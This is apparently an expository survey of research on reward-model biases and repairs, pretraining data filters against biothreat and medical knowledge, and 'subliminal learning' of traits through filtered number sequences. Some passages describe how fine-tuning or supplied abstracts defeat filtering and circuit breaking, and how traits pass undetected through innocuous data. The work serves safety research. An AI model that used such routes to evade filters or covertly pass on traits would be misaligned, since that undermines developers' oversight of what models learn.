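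In earlier work with this method, one developer's two reward models ranked different words highest, although they were trained on the same preference data. The model built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked variants of "Freedom" highest. To measure the difference more systematically, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models with 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

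With a prompt for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed with a prompt for the worst thing, as expected if they reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, a Gemma reward model's ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama reward model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

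The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assign to these words, in both their instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions. This suggests that the pattern comes from pretraining, but published reward models also differ in their training data and settings. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference data and settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and searched the full vocabulary each time.

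In the run on 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The team also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did, and shrinking the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 preferences or more.

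That figure does not apply to all reward models. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both those built on Gemma and those built on Llama after training on 100,000 preferences. A published pair of reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000, but their developers had added a training term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may also preserve its values. The experiments covered only one pair of values, and correcting several at once might take more data.

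The preference loss helps explain why the gap lasts. Few people compare one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, and where the data provide no training signal, the reward model keeps something close to its initial tendencies. An accuracy benchmark also wouldn't count a preference for freedom over love as an error, and all ten reward models did well on the first RewardBench. A developer who changed the base model to gain a few points of accuracy could change these preferences without noticing.

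It is less certain how much this matters for a released model. The study measured scores for single words, and any effect on a trained policy's behaviour is inferred from them. Christian and colleagues point to earlier results in which longer responses showed the same patterns, which makes the inference more plausible.

### Removing one bias from the scores

Suppose an audit finds that a reward model favours long answers. The obvious repair is to measure how much the score rises with length and subtract that amount. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) generalises this kind of repair.

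They describe each response by a list of features $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$, such as its length, how confident it sounds and how much it flatters. The reward model's reliance on these features is the set of coefficients in the best linear fit to its scores on the audit distribution:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\, r]$$

The coefficient $g_i$ is the change in the fitted score when feature $i$ rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. The repair subtracts that feature's contribution:

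$$M_i(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If the developer fits the repaired scores again on the same audit distribution, the coefficient for feature $i$ is exactly zero and the other coefficients are unchanged, so by this measure the repair affected only feature $i$.

The trained policy may still change in other ways, and a simplified case shows how. Suppose that the features of the reference model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the reward is linear, $r = g^{\top}\phi$. The KL-regularised optimum then has a density proportional to

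$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,g^{\top}\phi\Big)$$

Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean of $\Sigma g/\beta$. Changing the reward coefficients therefore shifts the policy's mean by $\Sigma/\beta$ times the change, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations in the reference model's writing.

Take two features, length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations, and let $\beta = 1$. Suppose that the reference model's shorter responses tend to sound more confident, perhaps because they leave out qualifications, so that the correlation is −0.5. Adding a length penalty of weight 1 moves the average response by

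$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Length falls by one standard deviation and confidence rises by half a standard deviation, although the penalty does not depend on confidence. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, the same reward and penalty would reduce length by the same amount but leave confidence unchanged.

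The developer might try to fix this by also penalising confidence, with weight 0.5. For the reference model with the correlation of −0.5, the two penalties together cut length by 0.75 and leave confidence unchanged. For the reference model with no correlation, they lower confidence by 0.5, which could be a new fault. The right correction to the reward model therefore depends on which policy will train against it.

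Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward (what the developer wants) does not depend on it when the other features are held constant. They classify a repair by comparing the policies that result from the original and repaired reward models. The classification depends on how the true reward changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature shifts |
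|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can occur because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would help. It can also occur because the feature carried real information, as length does when a longer answer is more complete. Rescaling the correction generally does not solve that problem. The outcome can also depend on the audit data, because the coefficient $g_i$ is computed from them. A repair computed from human judgements can succeed where one computed from a language model's judgements fails.

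### Why a better test set cannot certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can reliably tell these outcomes apart, even if it is computed using the true reward. A larger or more careful benchmark drawn from that distribution would therefore not be enough.

The proof uses four pipelines that differ only in the reference model. In all four, the reward model's score is $\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3$, the true reward is $\phi_3$, and the repair removes $\phi_1$. All four also have the same audit responses, in which the three features are uncorrelated. By the formula above, the repair changes the average of $\phi_2$ by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and the average true reward by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$. The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$, using 0.1 for a correlation that can be any small positive number in the proof.

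| Correlation of $\phi_1$ with $\phi_2$ | Correlation of $\phi_1$ with $\phi_3$ | Change in $\phi_2$ | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every quantity that a benchmark could compute, including accuracy and the correlation between the scores and the true reward, is the same in all four rows because the reference model's correlations are not in the audit data. More prompts or more reliable labels would not help. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model with a high benchmark score can fail when it is used to train a policy from another lineage.

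The theorem shows only that such cases exist. It also relies on the audit responses differing from the reference model's own. A developer who audits on responses that the reference model wrote, and who knows $\beta$, can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the trained policy would write. This works while the policy stays close to the reference model. The estimate becomes unreliable once the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely writes, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight.

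Accuracy benchmarks also don't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking of responses, but it has the same effect on RL as halving $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point advantage multiplies a response's odds by about 7.4 at the optimum, and doubling the scores raises that factor to about 55. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a repair can change both how strongly and in what direction RL pushes the policy.

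### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that ranked first in Malik and colleagues' comparison. They trained for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using GRPO with $\beta = 0.02$. GRPO is an RL method that compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same prompt. They subtracted $\lambda$ points of reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

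| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

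The comparison is a proper ablation, with repeated seeds and a version without the penalty. In that version, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-RL levels, so the penalty, not RL alone, caused the damage. How it did so is less clear. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 points, and some of that fall may come directly from having less room to work out an answer. The experiment also covers only one policy and one reward model. It is good evidence that a repair aimed at length can harm accuracy, but weaker evidence that the pressure moved from length to confidence.

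It is hard to predict which feature will change, because a correlation between two features makes substitution possible but RL may not produce it. In a separate measurement, the team analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. By the Gaussian formula, penalising length should therefore increase sycophancy, but there was no measurable increase in the GRPO experiment.

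Published repairs can fail in a related way. Lamparth and colleagues retested two of them on five reward models with best-of-N sampling. One repair fits a smooth curve to the relation between score and length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses pooled. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models then favoured shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the repair. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer responses after the repair.

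The pooled figure was misleading because it mixed differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. A policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it is given. If hard questions draw long answers and high scores, the pooled correlation reflects that pattern even though the pattern doesn't affect what the policy learns. In the retests, length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case.

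The team also surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward biases and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, including the two methods that Lamparth and colleagues retested, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another twelve showed an improvement in the trained policy's responses but did not report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the true reward on the policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the confidence of those responses, which is the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. Nobody therefore knows how often substitution occurs. The methods may still work, and one of the two retested methods improved results on four of the five reward models.

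### How much of a reward bias reaches the policy

Real training runs stop short of the KL-regularised optimum. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a bias in a reward model and measured how much of it the policy picked up. They wanted to give outsiders a way to detect whether a company trains on documents that users upload, which many companies promise not to do.

The auditor inserts a rare marker into some documents and gives slightly better feedback when the response to such a document contains an unusual string, such as a run of random capital letters. If the company trains on both the documents and the feedback, the reward model should learn to prefer that string when the marker is present, and the policy should become more likely to write it. Chen and colleagues simulated this on two datasets, RepliQA for question answering and QMSum for meeting summaries.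 For each dataset, they trained 50 policies with access to the documents and 50 without, and planted the marker in 1% of the examples.

The marker raised the reward model's score for the string by 0.48 on RepliQA and 0.53 on QMSum, but it raised the string's log-probability under the trained policy by only about 0.08 and 0.12. The researchers divide the second pair of figures by the first and report that 17% to 23% of the bias reached the policy. They describe RL as a lossy channel.

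The percentage is hard to interpret because it divides a change in log-probability by a change in reward score, and these have different units. Multiplying all the reward scores and $\beta$ by ten would leave the policy the same but make the percentage a tenth as large. The figures do show that the policies were far from the optimum. The KL coefficients were 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO. If the marker changed only the string's score, a reward advantage of 0.48 would raise the string's log-odds at the optimum by 48 for PPO and 12 for GRPO. The observed change was 0.08, so the KL penalty can hardly explain the loss on its own. A more likely reason is that the policy seldom wrote the string during a short training run, since RL can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. Chen and colleagues note that very rare strings are hard to plant for this reason.

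The effect also varied between policies. Some had clearly picked up the bias, while others looked as if they had never been exposed to it. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without documents, the test correctly flagged 67% of those trained with documents on RepliQA and 60% on QMSum. When only 0.1% of the examples contained the marker, the signal almost disappeared.

A large bias in a reward model's scores may thus have little effect on the policy if it concerns something the policy rarely does. Biases such as a preference for length or flattery remain a concern, because they apply to ordinary responses and so affect training at every step. An auditor cannot distinguish the two cases from the reward model's scores alone, and also needs to know how often the policy writes the responses in question.

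### Testing a repair on the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues also prove a positive theorem alongside their impossibility theorem. A developer can identify the outcome of a repair given responses from the policies trained on the original and repaired reward models, a list of spurious features, and a way to measure the true reward. The outcome is determined by how the averages of the spurious features and the true reward change between the two policies. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, but a developer can use it to decide what to collect.

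They recommend using the repaired reward model in best-of-N sampling or a short RL run, then measuring the true reward and at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the responses. Developers should do this with at least two reference models of different lineages, because a repair that works for one can fail for another. Developers should also report the scale of the scores before and after the repair, and estimate each bias from differences between responses to the same prompt, which avoids the pooling problem.

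Best-of-N takes less compute because it involves no training. With 1,000 prompts and 16 responses each, a reference model generates 16,000 responses once, and any number of reward models can then score them. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models this way. But best-of-16 can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 16, so it may miss a substitution that appears only after the policy has moved further from the reference model.

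An RL test is closer to actual use than an accuracy benchmark, but it takes much more compute. The benchmark needs one pass of the reward model over several thousand stored responses. Training two reference models against both the original and the repaired reward model, with four random seeds for each pairing, takes 16 runs. The length-penalty experiment needed 12 runs of 600 steps for a single reference model of 3 billion parameters. A developer with a large policy may not have enough compute to do 16 runs for every small repair, and a smaller policy is an imperfect substitute because its responses may have different correlations.

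Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. If a developer checks three unaffected features, each with a 5% chance of appearing to shift by accident, the chance that at least one does is about 14% if the errors are independent. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution. A clean result covers only the tracked features, and the bias may have moved to one that nobody measured.

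The true reward is the hardest item to obtain. In the length-penalty experiment, accuracy on factual questions could stand in for it because those questions have known answers. For tone or helpfulness, people have to judge the new policy's responses, and again after every repair.

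## What does a data filter remove, and what gets through?

A data filter is easier to test on its own than a reward model. During training, a policy shifts towards outputs that its reward model scores too highly, but web pages don't change in response to a filter. The developer can therefore measure a filter's errors on the kind of documents it will sort. From those errors, the developer can tell what the model will train on, but not what it will be unable to do, because that depends on what it can learn from the remaining documents.

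### From a list of words to a threshold

Many filters combine a rule that takes little compute with a classifier that takes more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used 24,453 research papers that the makers of a public benchmark had collected.

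The rule is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, and the filter flags any document that contains two or more of them. To build the list, the team had a language model extract terms from 15,231 of the papers and then confirm that each term was relevant by itself. They removed terms common in general biology by keeping only those for which target papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. Looking up words takes so little computing power that the filter can check all 410 million pretraining documents.

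The classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each document the blocklist flags is a target, and the filter removes the document if the estimate is above a threshold. The blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents in the mid-training data. With the classifier added, the filter removed 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5, and 5.0% at 0.0105, the threshold the team used most.

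A threshold of about 1% makes sense for a developer who would much rather lose harmless text than miss a target. If missing one target is as bad as losing $C$ harmless documents, and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best rule is to remove every document whose probability of being a target is above $1/(1+C)$. A threshold of 0.0105 therefore treats missing one target as being as bad as losing about 94 harmless documents.

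### Auditing the filter alone

To audit a filter, a developer compares its decisions with the labels on a test set. Recall is the share of targets, the documents the filter is meant to remove, that it does remove. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are targets. If 1% of 1,000,000 documents are targets, a filter with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% removes 9,500 targets and 19,800 harmless documents. Its precision is about 32%, and 500 targets get through.

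| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless documents | 19,800 | 970,200 |

Precision is 9,500 out of 29,300, or 32%, so two thirds of what the filter removes is harmless. Targets fall from 1% of the data to 0.05%. In general, with $\pi$ for the share of targets, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

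On a test set with equal numbers of target and harmless documents, the same filter would have 98% precision. A developer who saw only that figure would badly underestimate how much harmless text the filter removes.

The published audit of the blocklist has the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues report 98% recall and 58% precision, with precision falling to 44% when they added labelled web pages to the test set. More than a third of the test documents were targets, a far higher share than on the web. The blocklist had also already flagged all the added pages, so each harmless one counted as a false positive. In the real pretraining data, the blocklist flagged 8.4% of documents. If 1% of all documents in that data were targets, precision could be at most 12%.

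Recall is harder to establish because it depends on how many targets the filter missed. The targets in the test set were research papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The team had built the blocklist from similar papers, so its recall on forum posts or news reports could be lower than 98%. A developer could check by labelling a random sample of the documents that the filter kept. In the worked example, only about one in 1,900 of the kept documents is a target, so finding ten targets would mean labelling about 19,000 documents.

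Adding the classifier can lower recall but never raise it, because the classifier runs only on what the blocklist has flagged. If the blocklist catches 98% of targets and the classifier confirms 95% of those, the two together catch 93%. Even high recall can leave many targets in a large corpus. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication. At the rates in the worked example, filtering a corpus of that size would leave 4.85 million targets.

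### What the filtered models did not know

A developer has to train a model to find out whether the targets left after filtering are enough to teach it what the filter was meant to keep out. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one for each combination of filters. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so other text replaced what the filters removed. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing the documents, as a developer would do in practice.

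The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology related to biological weapons. The original questions are a poor measure of knowledge, because always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three language models all answered the same 32% of the questions correctly from the options alone. The team dropped that 32%. It also ran a version in which the model doesn't see the options, and its answer is whichever of the four it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

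| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
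| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

When the answer options were hidden, every filtered model scored close to chance. Scores with the options shown stayed above 25%, perhaps because the models could still rule out implausible answers. Removing everything on the blocklist lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the general average by half a point. Where filtering appeared to raise that average, the gain came almost entirely from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Without LAMBADA, the unfiltered model averages 59.0 and the best filtered one 59.2. Because there was only one model per combination, small differences between the filters could be due to chance. The full two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

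### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in, or putting it in the prompt

These models are meant for open release, so anyone who downloads one can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on the same collection of papers that defined the target, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas attackers had typically undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and often far fewer.

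One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces usable internal activations. Without an attack, it suppressed the biothreat answers about as well as filtering did. However, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that the parameters still hold, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

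In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much, and the team points out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. The team expects good training data to be harder to get. The benchmark's makers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and assembling really dangerous material would take more expertise.

The protection failed when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of target papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them in a prompt. A filtered model with a search tool could find the facts and answer in the same way. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even with the abstract, but none of the defences worked when the team combined fine-tuning with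 the abstracts. The ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could let vetted users connect a restricted database and keep it from everyone else.

Filtering seems to work less well against behaviour that requires no special facts. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, and found them not consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding papers rewritten to be full of errors to the filtered data, but this did not help, and the models' scores on the biothreat questions often rose.

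### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. One reason is that models can learn a lot from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of the English pages it was trained on. A document filter would have to discard every page containing those phrases to remove them.

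Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because models small enough for repeated experiments know too little to be tested on dangerous skills. They labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. They selected about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any activity on those features, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Finally, they used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that could process the entire corpus.

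There are two ways to use the result. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but gives no training signal for predicting them. Removal also withholds that signal, and it replaces each medical token with a placeholder so the model never sees it.

To compare token and document filters, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data filtered at thresholds that removed 3% to 50% of the tokens. When the two methods made a model equally bad at predicting medical text, the token filter left it better at predicting biology. This advantage grew with model size across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent model used about 1/30 of the computing power.

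Measuring prediction loss makes a method that directly blocks practice at prediction look more effective, so the 7,000 figure may overstate the loss of usable skill. Tests of that skill also showed a large effect. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On open health questions, a language-model judge rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores outside biology and medicine did not change noticeably.

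Fine-tuning restored the missing medical skill more easily than the results of *Deep Ignorance* might suggest. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens of medical text needed to bring each 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's loss. Token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, a method that makes a trained model unlearn a subject. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as many as RMU. The two projects used different subjects, safeguards and measures of recovery, so the size of filtering's advantage over post-training methods probably depends on the case.

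When Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold can compensate. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with much of the rest, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. It is uncertain whether the trend with model size will continue. A much larger model might learn medicine from the few passages the filter misses, and filtering would then start to become less effective with scale.

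### A filtered model that is still good at hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied a filter to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion parameters. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

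The comparison does not isolate the data filter. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from both the mid-training data and the RL tasks. The 9.5 points are the joint effect of both changes, and their separate effects can't be measured without a version that had only one of them.

The previous model scored 33% on the same test, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Without the measures, the new model would have gained 57.5 points, and the measures reduced that gain by about a sixth. Moonshot deliberately kept general coding skill, which probably explains much of the remaining gain, because understanding a program well is most of what it takes to find its flaws. Virology may be easier to filter, since its facts are harder to work out from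 other subjects.

### A preference that passes through number sequences

In all these cases, a better filter would have caught more of the unwanted material. But some traits can pass through data that contains nothing for a filter to catch. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the first clear case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025).

In one experiment, researchers gave a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls", and asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl, even though the lists contained no text about owls for a filter to remove.

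Other researchers have since found that the signal in the numbers is concentrated at a few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different digits, and that transfer mostly disappears if the student isn't trained on those positions. They have also found that some numbers are linked to a concept inside the model, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A list containing 087 looks like any other to a person or a content classifier.

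Students may also pick up something different from what their teacher had. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers instructed to love or to hate cats. The original model named a cat as an animal it loves in 8% of answers. Students of the cat-loving teacher did so in 42%, and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, so they had mainly picked up the topic. But for the colour crimson, only students of the teacher that loved it often named it as their favourite. When the team used a student to interpret an image generator's prompts, images of the student's animal also became more common, by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points.

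### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why this can happen when the teacher and the student start from the same parameters. In simplified form, let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting point, and suppose that the teacher has acquired its trait through a small change $\delta$ to those parameters. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output on input $x$ with respect to its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

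$$\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J(x)\delta\|^2\big] \ge 0$$

The student's parameters never move against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged to a first approximation.

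Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Both affect the numbers it writes, through the sum $a + 0.5b$, but only $b$ controls its preference for owls. Raising the teacher's $b$ by 1 raises its number output by 0.5. A student trained to imitate the numbers changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so with learning rate $\eta$, $a$ rises by $0.5\eta$ and $b$ by $0.25\eta$. The higher $b$ slightly strengthens the student's preference for owls. In a student with a different starting point, a higher $b$ might lower the number output. Imitating the same rise of 0.5 would then lower $b$ and weaken the preference.

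The theorem covers one small step and a student that imitates the teacher's full output. It does not give the size of the effect. In the owl experiment, the teacher follows an instruction and its parameters are unchanged, so the theorem applies only by analogy. The theorem also does not prove that transfer requires a shared starting point, although Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models and many readers concluded that a shared start was necessary.

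### The dispute over the conditions

Others questioned whether the effect would occur in ordinary training at all. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, it learns two narrow matrices and uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and the rank $r$ is the number of columns of $B$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction to it has only 65,536. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights directly.

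Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the LoRA rank while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model. When the teacher favored wolves, the student's answers mentioned a wolf 1% of the time at rank 1, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. For other animals, the rate peaked at other ranks. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

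Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depended on the system prompt. In one case, they fine-tuned the student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt and in 1% under Qwen's usual prompt. They regard this as evidence that the effect is fragile. It is also a problem for auditors, because a test with the wrong system prompt would miss the preference.

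Transfer rose and then fell with rank because Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, and in their setup low ranks need a higher one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, and found the strongest transfer at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

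Full fine-tuning also produced strong transfer when Feng and colleagues used 500,000 lists. Repeating a smaller set many times did not have the same effect, so the number of different examples mattered. They suggest that a student can memorise a small set of examples, but that imitating the teacher as a whole is simpler when the set is large. That would also explain why penalties meant to limit how far a model changes made transfer stronger. They reported each student's results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical run.

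Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models whose versions differ in random initialisation or pretraining data. Some Pythia versions that were supposed to differ in initialisation turned out to share it, so the team trained new ones. They compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers, and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

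| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those (points) | Largest rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
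| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initialisation, same data | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row has more of these students than expected by chance, so transfer does not require a shared initialisation. A shared initialisation is also not enough for strong transfer, since OLMo pairs that shared only their initialisation did no better than pairs that shared neither initialisation nor data. The large difference came from using the same finished model as teacher and student.

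The medians make transfer between different models look stronger than it usually is, because they exclude every student that failed to beat the controls. In most rows with different models, this excludes more than half of the students. The largest rises in Pythia often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model under full fine-tuning, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' results on larger datasets.

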